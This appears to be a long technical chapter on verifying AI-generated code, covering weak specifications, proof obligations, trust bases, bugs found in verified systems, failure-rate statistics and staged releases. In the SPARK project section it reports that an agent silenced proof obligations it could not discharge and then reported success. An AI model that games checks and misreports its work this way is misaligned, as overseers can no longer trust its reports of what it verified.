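Some systems produce verified code with almost no specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. When they used Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of short exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted ones had no postcondition. The verifier had established that those programs were well formed and would finish, but it had not checked their answers.

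Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5 per cent of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8 per cent on another failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues give a toy example of how this can happen. A function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires a result that isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets the specification. They caution that a failed test doesn't prove that the specification was at fault.

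A weak condition is easy to write because it is true of correct code. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B added checks to correct programs. It scored 0.89 out of 1 for checks that could run and 0.63 for checks that held on correct runs, but only 0.26 for rejecting faulty variants. A typical weak check was that a list's length is at least zero, which is true of any list.

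Models also copy faults from the code into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the requirement and the code for each of 1,403 C programs, without revealing which 903 were wrong. A good specification should make verification fail when the program is wrong. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs got a specification that described the requirement correctly and made verification fail for that reason.

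Wrong programs passed verification in 185 of the 2,709 attempts (6.8 per cent). An automatic classification, which agreed only moderately with human judgement, attributed 111 of these passes to a specification that described the faulty behaviour and 74 to one that was too weak. Correct programs passed in 277 of 1,500 attempts (18.5 per cent), and they often failed because the specification was malformed or too hard to prove. A pass was only about 2.7 times as likely for a correct program as for a wrong one, so it is weak evidence that a program is correct, even though a team might describe the program as "formally verified".

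Wang and colleagues also had the models first work out the conditions from the requirement and then revise them using the verifier's messages. This raised the share of faithful specifications for wrong programs from 25.0 to 29.5 per cent. For GPT-5.5, the revisions themselves slightly lowered the number of faithful specifications. When verification fails, the model has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong, and it can make verification pass by changing the specification.

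Generating code and specification together makes proofs much easier to complete. In *From Natural Language to Verified C*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had models write C code in a form that suits the verifier, then checked the proved specification against the request. Their success rate on three benchmarks rose from 5.5 to 44.5 per cent, from 44.3 to 80.0 and from 6.5 to 58.7. Their final check rejects specifications that are empty, inconsistent or unclear, but it accepts those with some real content from the request, so a specification that omits half of the task could count as a success.

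### Why no formal check can establish intent

A formal check compares two written things, such as code with a specification or one specification with another. If the requester has not written down part of what they want, a tool cannot check anything against that part. The requester can write it down, but the result is another specification, and somebody still has to decide whether it matches what the requester wants.

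Comparing two specifications catches some mistakes, as comparing two programs does. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models write postconditions as logical statements and paired each one with a version that a computer can run on examples. For just over a third of the problems, the runnable version came directly from the logical statement, and for the rest a model wrote it separately. The researchers then proved that the two versions agreed. Experts reviewed 300 of these problems and found errors in 21. In nine cases both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof that they agreed was correct but did not reveal the error.

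There may be no single right specification. One Django issue in *SWE-Proof* was a request for deleting an object to also clear its identifier in memory. The Nagini version of the specification required, among other things, that a refused deletion leave the object unchanged. The Velvet version required only that the identifier be cleared and the reported count be right. The English version ruled out an extra database query, which none of the formal versions mentioned. The pipeline accepted them all, although code can meet one without meeting the others.

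The written sources of intent can also contradict each other. In an issue for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the requester proposed capping certain thresholds at one, but the official fix put infinity at the start of the list of thresholds, and the hidden test requires it. A specification cannot follow both the issue and the test, so somebody had to choose between them, and a proof could not have settled the choice.

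### Checking a specification

A team can still find many mistakes in a specification before relying on it. *SWE-Proof* used versions of the first three checks below, at a scale that few teams would want to match. The fourth check needs a person who knows what the program is for.

A person or a model can test a specification by writing the laziest or most harmful program that still meets every condition. For `split`, such a program could give everything to the last recipient, because the rule only requires the parts to sum to the total. It could also return a single part equal to the total, so the formal version needs a condition that there is one part for each weight. A reader would assume this, but a verifier checks only the stated conditions. The specification shouldn't come from the code under test, because it may then describe that code's faults as intended behaviour.

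**The specification should reject the known bug.** The original `split` must fail verification, and it should fail because of 1, 1, 1, −1 or a similar result. A verifier can also time out, which doesn't show that the specification excludes the bug. If new code has no known bug, the team can check the specification against faults from similar programs.

**The specification should be run on examples**, including correct results, wrong results and inputs that the precondition has to accept, such as four recipients or a total of zero. The one-cent rule should accept both 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 for 2 cents, unless the company cares who gets paid. Models can help produce examples, but a model's judgement of the specification is a poor substitute for running it on them. *AfterVibe* (2026) reports that *Verus-SpecGym* found that execution caught errors that model judges missed. *Intent-aligned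 Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) splits the request into small requirements and writes tests for each. This seems particularly useful for finding incomplete scope, because a wrong example that the specification accepts then shows which requirement it leaves out.

**The person who wants the program should read the specification.** It should be in ordinary language, with a few worked examples and a list of what it leaves open, such as who gets the spare cents and whether refunds must reverse payments. One example should show weights of 30 and 20 dividing 100 cents into 60 and 40. The one-cent rule accepts that result, and if the team has misread the weights, no amount of testing with wrong code, known bugs and examples based on the same reading would reveal the mistake. If the requester replies that the numbers were percentages, the team has to change the specification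 and then `split`.

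## What a machine-checked proof guarantees and what it assumes

Suppose the requester confirms that the weights are relative shares and accepts the one-cent rule. The specification now excludes 1, 1, 1, −1, and the team wants to know whether a repaired `split` meets it on every input. Unlike tests, a proof can settle that, as long as several assumptions outside the proof also hold.

### From code to proof obligations

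A proof obligation is a logical statement that a tool must prove before it reports the code as verified. The tool computes the obligations from the code and the specification, usually by working backwards from the postcondition. For each line, it works out what must be true before the line runs for the required condition to be true afterwards.

The one-cent rule implies that no part of a payment is negative, and this simpler condition is enough to show the method. Let R be the sum of all the parts except the last. The adjustment in `split` sets the last part to total − R, so the last part is non-negative afterwards only if, beforehand,

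R ≤ total.

The line before the adjustment sets each part to its share rounded to the nearest cent. The tool substitutes that formula into R and adds the precondition. It must then prove that, for every non-negative total and all non-negative weights that don't sum to zero, the rounded parts of everyone but the last recipient add up to no more than the total. This is false, since R is 3 when the total is 2 cents and there are four equal weights.

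Now suppose the code rounds every share down instead. If W is the sum of the weights, a part p for a recipient of weight w satisfies W × p ≤ total × w. Adding this up for everyone but the last recipient, whose weight is v, gives

W × R ≤ total × (W − v) ≤ total × W.

W is positive, so dividing by it gives R ≤ total, and the obligation holds. No step used a particular total or number of recipients, so the result covers every input that meets the precondition, including those nobody thought of. (A full repair also has to spread out the leftover cents to meet the one-cent rule, which adds more obligations.)

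The number of times a loop will run is unknown when the tool checks the program, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that should be true before every pass. The tool then generates obligations to prove that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies the required result when the loop stops.

A verifier's failure to prove an obligation doesn't show that the code is wrong. Wang and Sun give the example of a C function that returns the first position of a value in a list. With suitable invariants, the verifier proved all 24 obligations. When the invariants left out the fact that no earlier position held the value, it failed to prove one of 22. Another version did the same search with pointers, which hid how far the search had got, and the verifier failed to prove nine of 19.

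### Solvers and proof kernels

Many verifiers pass their obligations to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for values that meet the precondition but violate the required condition. If it proves that none exist, the obligation is met. If it finds some, such as 2 cents and four equal weights, the programmer gets them as a counterexample. The solver can also run out of time, especially on formulas that multiply two unknown numbers, as `total*w` does.

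With a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, a person, a model or a search program supplies an explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a few fixed rules. De Moura (2026) writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code, so people can audit all of it. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and has an interest in its success.

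The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. However, the kernel cannot check whether the specification is the right one.

### No run-time errors and the right answer

Programmers use "verified" for results of very different strength. The weaker kind is a proof that the program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list or producing a number too large for its type. A verifier can generate the conditions that must be proved using only the code, without a description of what the program is for.

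A proof of functional correctness is stronger than a proof that rules out run-time errors, because it shows that the results meet a postcondition. If there is at least one recipient and the weights don't sum to zero, the original Python version of `split` has none of those run-time errors, but it still divides 2 cents into 1, 1, 1 and −1.

### A proof about the wrong integers

The argument about rounding down treated the total and the weights as mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. Python integers behave this way too, as long as there is enough memory. But suppose a model translates `split` into C and stores every number in a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. For a total of 200,000,000 cents and a weight of 10, the code has to calculate

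2 × 200,000,000 × 10 = 4,000,000,000,

which doesn't fit. The C language doesn't define what happens next. If the number wraps round, as it often does, it becomes −294,967,296. With two recipients of weight 10, `split` would then return −7,374,181 and 207,374,181 instead of 100,000,000 each. These parts still add up to the total.

A proof about unbounded integers would be valid but would not reveal errors that occur when a number is too large for the program's fixed-size integers. AI models can also miss this difference. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a number, and none mentioned that the two versions treat very large numbers differently.

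A verifier for fixed-size integers would have to prove that each multiplication stays within the limit. It couldn't do so until the programmer either used a larger type or limited the total and weights in the precondition.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single automatic method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, such as dividing money correctly. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

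For any program M, we can write a function that runs M, ignores its result, and then divides the money correctly. If the specification requires an answer, this function meets it exactly when M stops. A method that could determine whether each attempt at `split` meets the specification could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this.

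The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, like the one about rounding down, or a tool that sometimes gives no result but is always correct when it gives one. A team also doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can require a proof with each change and send back code without one, even if the code is correct. Programmers can then write the code to make the proof easier, like the version of the C search function that exposed how far it had got.

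### The Ada/SPARK project of July 2026

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project at the German security company secunet in which AI agents wrote security software and helped prove it using SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, generates the proof obligations and sends them to solvers. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the code, specifications and proof steps. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results.

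GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations for about 77,700 lines of code. Of these, 5,039 were for a hash map (a structure for looking up stored values) that a person had written, and the other 44,241 were for the agents' software.

| Software | Obligations | Proved functionally correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 34,820 | SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange |
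| Hash map, written by a person | 5,039 | All of it |
| TLS 1.3 and a chat client | 3,496 | None |
| Certificate authority | 2,696 | The parts that read certificates and web requests |
| IKEv2, for private networks | 2,039 | None |
| SSH, for remote login | 1,190 | None |

For nearly everything else, GNATprove established only that there were no run-time errors, including for all the network protocols and the post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. One of those schemes, used for signatures, also has a proof that a signature made with a new key passes the scheme's own check. The total of 49,280 is a poor measure of how much the proofs established, because a check that a list position is in range counts as much as a check that the answer meets a stated condition.

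The solvers could not prove two of the obligations, one about byte positions in the post-quantum scheme ML-KEM and one about rearranging bits in AES, so the agent proved both in Isabelle.

At one point an agent silenced obligations that it could not discharge and reported success, which human review caught.

### Two faults that no obligation covered

FrodoKEM, another of the post-quantum schemes, comes in several sizes called parameter sets. One routine packs a message into a list of numbers, and the agent's version always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. GNATprove had proved every obligation, and the code passed the published test vectors for the smallest set. The vectors for the larger sets exposed the fault.

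This seems closer to a missing specification than a wrong one, because GNATprove had checked FrodoKEM only for run-time errors and no proof obligation described the right encoding. Philipp, however, presents it as a correct proof of a wrong specification.

The SSH fault was harder to find. After two computers agree on a shared secret, each calculates its encryption keys by hashing four fields in a fixed order: the secret, a hash of the earlier exchange, a letter that identifies the key, and a session identifier. The agent swapped the second and third fields. GNATprove proved every obligation, and the opening exchange also appeared to work, because it doesn't use the resulting keys. But when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the first encrypted packet failed.

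Two copies of the agent's program could have exchanged packets without any trouble, because both would have calculated the same wrong keys.

A functional specification taken from the standard could have exposed both faults as failed proof obligations. But in this project the agent would have written that specification too, and might have swapped the fields there as well. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that verifiers can use, so that each project doesn't have to write its own.

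### The saving of 20 to 40 times

Philipp estimates, based on FrodoKEM alone, that the agents reduced the human effort by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable program and proof, while the agent's version took about six hours of supervision, which gives a factor of 40. Counting the time spent on review and on developing the agent's instructions reduces the factor to about 20.

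Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. It involves one developer and one module, and in both cases the proof covered only run-time errors, so the figure may not apply to functional correctness. The figure also counts only human hours and leaves out the cost of running the models, which was low. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees.

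### The trust base

A proof's trust base is everything that the proof doesn't establish but that must be true for its conclusion to apply to the running program. The table lists the main parts, with an example of how each could go wrong.

| Part of the trust base | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Specification | It omits a rule, such as the order of fields in SSH. |
| Axioms | The proof assumes that a library function always rounds down, but it rounds negative numbers towards zero. |
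| Proof tools | The verifier reports success after its solver has crashed. |
| Compiler | It turns correct source code into wrong machine code. |
| Hardware | A memory error changes a weight after the program has checked it. |
| Unverified interfaces | The code that reads a payment file passes on a wrong total. |
| Timing | The answer is right, but the time it takes reveals a secret key. |

The SPARK project assumed no mathematical axioms, but it relied on every other part. An ordinary compiler produced the machine code. GNATprove could not check the code for random numbers and network connections, so it assumed this code met its specification. The agents also had to keep running times independent of secret keys. Philipp used tools to measure this for several of the cryptographic programs, but didn't prove it.

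Some projects also rely on a translator being correct. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI systems then prove it correct. If the translation changes what the code does, the proof is about a different program. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports gaps of this kind in Hax, which translates Rust for verification.

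### Where the bugs lay in verified systems

A long trust base matters because its parts sometimes fail. Several groups have looked for bugs in verified software, and most of the bugs they found were outside the proved code.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

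The CompCert compiler comes with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. The testing tool Csmith found six bugs in which CompCert's front end, an early stage that the proof didn't cover, produced wrong code. In one, a comparison returned 0 instead of 1. Two other bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore produce that instruction with a number that didn't fit, although the next tool in the chain rejected it.

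Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimize the code, but found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested. After CompCert's developer extended the proof to more of the front end, the researchers tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code. This is strong evidence that the proof prevented mistakes, though Csmith didn't generate programs with some common features, such as text strings and decimal numbers.

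Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, of which eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications and three were in verification tools. In more than eight months of searching, they found no bugs in the proved protocols, which are hard to get right.

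Many of the bugs in the connecting code were ordinary mistakes. Verdi's server was written as if a single read from the network would always return a whole request, so it crashed if only part had arrived. More seriously, if the solver crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program had passed verification. The solver supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

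One of the specification bugs is disputed. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that its server no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the server still passed verification. A payout system with this flaw could pay someone twice. IronFleet's developers replied that their specification had never guaranteed that each request would be carried out only once.

These results suggest that teams should test verified software at the boundary between proved and unproved code. The tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for this boundary detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The results don't show that unverified parts are always worse, because the researchers looked hardest at particular parts of each system.

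AI-written proofs seem to follow the same pattern. De Moura reports that Claude, with little human guidance, converted the zlib compression library to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer had another Claude agent test the result with fuzzers. In more than 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the proved code.

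They did find a crash in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. The theorem would not have helped, since it concerns only data that the library has compressed, and the crash came from a specially made file. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program can write far past the end of the reserved space. This is the same kind of overflow as in the C version of `split`.

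Cryptographic libraries are a less favourable example. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in the partly verified libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* states that no bugs had so far been found in libcrux's verified code. The two accounts may cover different dates, and "verified code" may not include specifications and proofs. A buyer who saw only the word "verified" would not know about these differences, and Kobeissi recommends that developers document clearly what their proofs cover.

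### When the checker accepts a false proof

Proof tools can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short Lean "proof" of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. It relied on a function that extracts part of a text. When the requested part was one byte at an enormously high position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. This made it possible to prove in Lean that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction.

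The proof used an option that lets Lean accept the result of running compiled code, so its correctness depended on the compiler as well as the kernel. The kernel wasn't at fault. A careful reader could have noticed the dependence on the compiler by running Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms. The Lean team fixed the mismatch within five days.

A notice from Lean (2026) on 28 July describes a fault in Lean's kernel that a malicious program could use to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. A separate checker called nanoda did not have this fault, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the fault, showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. An honest proof is very unlikely to trigger such a fault by chance, but an attacker can look for a different fault in each checker. Two independent checkers therefore protect well against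 accidents but less well against attackers.

### The dispute over program proof

Critics have questioned for almost fifty years whether proofs of programs deserve the trust people place in mathematical theorems. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis wrote in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians believe a theorem because other people have read the proof, discussed it and used the result. Proofs of programs, they argued, are so long and dull that hardly anyone will read them, and mistakes are likely to survive. They also doubted that proofs of small textbook programs would lead to proofs of real ones, whose specifications are long and keep changing.

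James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do, because a proof concerns a program as an abstract object, while a running program is a physical process. Logic can show what follows from assumptions about a machine, but we can learn whether a particular machine fits them only by observing it.

Current advocates of machine-checked proof mostly argue about cost. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, an operating system core that had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would. Kleppmann argues that this changes if models write the proofs, and that teams could then rely on a proof instead of reading the code. De Moura also expects cheap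 proofs to spread well beyond safety-critical systems. Max Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, uses the term "vericoding" for this way of working, in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and its proof.

A proof kernel answers much of the 1979 objection, because nobody has to read 200,000 lines to know that each step follows. People can examine the kernel instead, and when they find a fault in it, as Kumar did, the repair improves every later check. But people still have to read the specification, which De Millo and colleagues expected to be long and unstable.

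Fetzer's objection still applies when proofs take less work to produce. Most of the trust base consists of assumptions that only observation can support. But the record of CompCert and the distributed systems suggests that proofs predict the behaviour of real machines quite well, at least for the parts they cover. A guarantee is still worth having even if it depends on an ordinary processor working correctly.

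Some of the advocates' claims are too strong. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true only if the specification is fixed and the checker is sound. Kleppmann called it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, but Kumar did it seven months later. De Moura and Kleppmann both accept that the hard part will be deciding what to prove. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and proving that a faster one gives the same results. This could work well for `split`, where the slow version might hand out the leftover cents one at a time.

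The case for using machine-checked proofs on ordinary software is still weak, because most successes so far involve cryptography, compression and other tasks with a detailed public standard. A company's payment rules have no such standard. In *SWE-Proof*, a model's specifications for everyday bug fixes often left out part of the task, so proofs may become easy to produce long before good specifications do.

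It is also uncertain whether proof is the best use of a team's time. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list reply about the study by Fonseca and colleagues, Jones (2017) argued that the fair way to compare techniques is to give each the same resources and see which produces the most reliable software. Philipp compared proofs by an agent with proofs by a person, which doesn't answer that question. In the SSH case, one connection to OpenSSH revealed a fault that 1,190 discharged proof obligations had missed, so a team with only a few hours might do better to start with that kind of test.

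## Estimating the remaining risk and releasing in stages

Residual risk is the chance that a program will still fail after it has passed every check. A team can estimate part of this risk from the number of tests the program has passed, and can limit the damage from the rest by releasing it to a few users first.

### The rule of three

Suppose a repaired `split` has passed 3,000 tests without a failure. Let p be the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen request. If the tests are independent, the probability that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that fits a clean run reasonably well, we can look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

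(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n tests all pass, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 passing tests the bound is 0.1 per cent, which still allows 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million passing tests.

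The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would all pass less than one time in twenty. The bound isn't an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero. If one of the tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If the team then repairs the fault, strictly speaking it has to start counting again, because the program has changed and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

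The tests also have to follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Suppose one payout in 5,000 is small enough, for its number of recipients, to make the original `split` return a negative part. A random sample of 3,000 payouts would miss all such cases about 55 per cent of the time. The team would then conclude, correctly, that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent, since the real rate is 0.02 per cent. Later, with the code unchanged, the company starts sharing small amounts of advertising revenue among many people, and one payout in 50 is of this kind. The failure rate is now 2 per cent, twenty times the bound.

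Hand-picked awkward cases don't count towards n, because they aren't a random sample of real use. They may well find more faults than random tests, but no formula converts their results into a failure rate. The rule also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. Three thousand tests that only compare sums would all pass on the original `split`, whatever the inputs.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

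For a program that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives a bound of 3/T failures per hour after T hours without a failure. Aircraft makers have to show that a failure that could destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which usually means less than one in 10^9 hours. To show this by testing alone, they would need about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 34 years, provided that the copies ran independently and under realistic conditions.

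Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered whether several separately written versions could avoid the problem. Suppose engineers test two versions for about 100,000 hours each and show that each fails in fewer than 3 in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 10^9 hours. But if even one in a thousand of their failures is shared, both fail together about 30 times as often. Checking for such rare shared failures would again take far too long, so the engineers would have to assume independence, which they have good reason to doubt after the experiments with students and coding agents.

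Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, but asked what a person should believe after a test without failures. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give about even odds of another t hours without one. The chance falls quickly for longer periods. On the same assumptions, 10,000 failure-free hours give about a 0.1 per cent chance that a fleet of aircraft will fly ten million hours without this failure.

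Few people start with no opinion, because engineers know how a team developed a program and how its earlier products performed. Littlewood and Strigini also considered this kind of evidence, but doubted that it could close such a large gap.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

Later work tried to calculate how much prior evidence can add. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo's *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013) starts from the probability that the program has no fault that could cause a failure. A proof or a very careful development process might support the belief that it has none.

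Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a program has no faults before they run n tests, and all n pass. If they are wrong, they have no idea how often the program fails. A high failure rate would probably have shown up in the tests, while a very low one is unlikely to matter in the next n runs. The worst case is somewhere in between, and even then the chance of another n runs without a failure is about 97 per cent. Engineers who were only 50 per cent sure could claim about 83 per cent. The claim also holds up much better over long periods, because a fault-free program never fails. For the engineers who were 90 per cent sure, the chance of failure-free running stays at 90 per cent or more however long the program is in use.

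The result depends on whether the engineers are right to be 90 per cent sure. Clean tests do little to check this, because a program that fails once in a billion runs will almost certainly pass a thousand tests. The engineers also have to allow for the chance that the proof covers too little, as in secunet's SSH program. Still, a level of confidence well above zero seems reasonable for a short program with a proof and a specification that several people have checked.

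### Estimating what a fuzzer has not yet seen

A fuzzer can easily run a million inputs, but when to stop it is often a matter of judgement. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer was used in certifying medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing to do or what residual risk was acceptable, so each security researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

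Ecologists have a similar problem when they count insect species in a rainforest. If they have caught many species only once, they have probably missed many others. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to testing. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the program's behavior on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, corresponds to the insect's species.

The simplest of these statistics is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking. If f₁ is the number of behaviours that have occurred exactly once in n inputs, then

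chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁/n.

The reason is that exactly f₁ of the n inputs triggered a behaviour that no other input did, so each of those f₁ inputs would have revealed a new behaviour if it had been run last.

Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 12 behaviours have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour is 12 in a million, or about one in 83,000. If no input has exposed an error so far, Böhme treats this figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one, because an error would itself be a new behaviour.

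If the inputs are independent, the rule of three gives a smaller upper bound from the same run, 3 in a million, with a stated level of confidence. It also avoids the Good-Turing estimate's odd result of zero when f₁ is zero. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue fuzzing, because it shows how much unfamiliar behaviour the fuzzer is still finding.

Böhme also gives formulas for predicting what more fuzzing would find, using f₂, the number of behaviours seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 6, the estimated number of undiscovered behaviours is f₁²/(2f₂) = 144/12 = 12. Another million inputs should reveal seven or eight of these and lower the chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour to about one in 227,000.

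Extending the prediction much further would be risky. *STADS* gives the example of a client who wants that chance to be below one in 100 million. By the formula, this takes only about 7.1 million more inputs, whereas the rule of three requires 300 million inputs without an error to support the same claim about errors. The prediction is much more optimistic because it in effect treats all the undiscovered behaviours as equally rare. If one of them is a thousand times rarer than the others, another seven million inputs will probably not reveal it.

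### Objections to these estimates

The oldest objection is that software isn't continuous. John Rushby pointed out in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical loads because it behaves similarly at the loads in between, whereas a program can behave very differently on two neighbouring inputs. For example, with four equal weights, `split` fails at 2 cents but works at 1 and 3. Böhme replies that these statistics treat the inputs as a random sample and don't assume continuity, just as a random sample of voters can support an estimate even if neighbours vote differently.

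That answers Rushby's point, but a program can still contain a branch that almost no input reaches. Böhme replies that typical programs don't resemble such constructed examples. This is less reassuring for security, because attackers choose their inputs, and an input a fuzzer would generate once in a billion tries may be easy for a person to construct. Böhme also cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that no amount of fuzzing gives any confidence that a program has no vulnerabilities. That is compatible with the Good-Turing estimate, which concerns only the next input this fuzzer generates.

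Most new paths are also harmless, and a fault can lie on a path that the fuzzer has already followed a million times. Every valid input to `split` takes essentially the same path, so if the fuzzer counts paths, f₁ soon falls to zero, even if some of the resulting parts are negative. The estimate covers this fault only if somebody has added a check that makes the fuzzer count a negative part as a separate behaviour. Böhme accepts this limit and compares it to that of a proof, which is only as good as its specification.

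The inputs usually aren't independent either. A coverage-guided fuzzer chooses later inputs based on what it found earlier. To see how much this matters, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months, in what he calls a preliminary study. The estimates had reasonably low bias, which decreased as the fuzzer ran more inputs.

Tests can also affect each other through the program's state. If a tester enters "1+1" twice into a calculator without clearing it, the input becomes "1+11+1". Böhme suggests restoring the same state before every test. This makes the statistics valid, but the tests then can't find faults that appear only after state has built up, like the one that stopped AWS from renewing its leases.

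The estimates also don't cover conditions that the generator can't produce. If a fuzzer generates only positive totals, even a trillion inputs without a failure won't test refunds. The same is true of heavy load, a changed database permission, or a date in a leap year if the fuzzer never changes the clock. Testing misses many unknown unknowns this way because the person who set up the generator didn't think of them.

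### Releasing to a few users first

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues from Rice's theorem that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities in modern software is practically unlimited. The theorem only weakly supports this claim, because a particular program may have few vulnerabilities or none. The paper recommends that organizations concentrate on distributing repairs quickly and building systems that can withstand failures, while continuing good engineering. This advice makes sense for any team that can't show it has found every vulnerability, even if few or none remain.

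In a staged release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users or servers, watches the results, and widens the release in steps if nothing goes wrong. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* describes such a system at Microsoft in 2020. Changes to its sign-in service went first to a validation ring, a group of machines with no customer data, and then to four more rings over several days.

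A staged release also exposes the software to inputs from the real operational profile, which laboratory tests often lack. Suppose a new version of `split` fails on one payout in 1,000, a rate that 3,000 clean tests can't quite rule out, and the company makes a million payouts a day. If the company uses the new version for 1 per cent of them, it can expect about 10 failures on the first day, compared with 1,000 in a full release. The chance of at least one failure that day is more than 99.99 per cent, so the team has an excellent chance of stopping the release if it detects the failures that occur.

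Rarer faults get through more easily. If a fault causes a failure once in 10 million requests, the probability that it appears at least once in a trial of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10 per cent.

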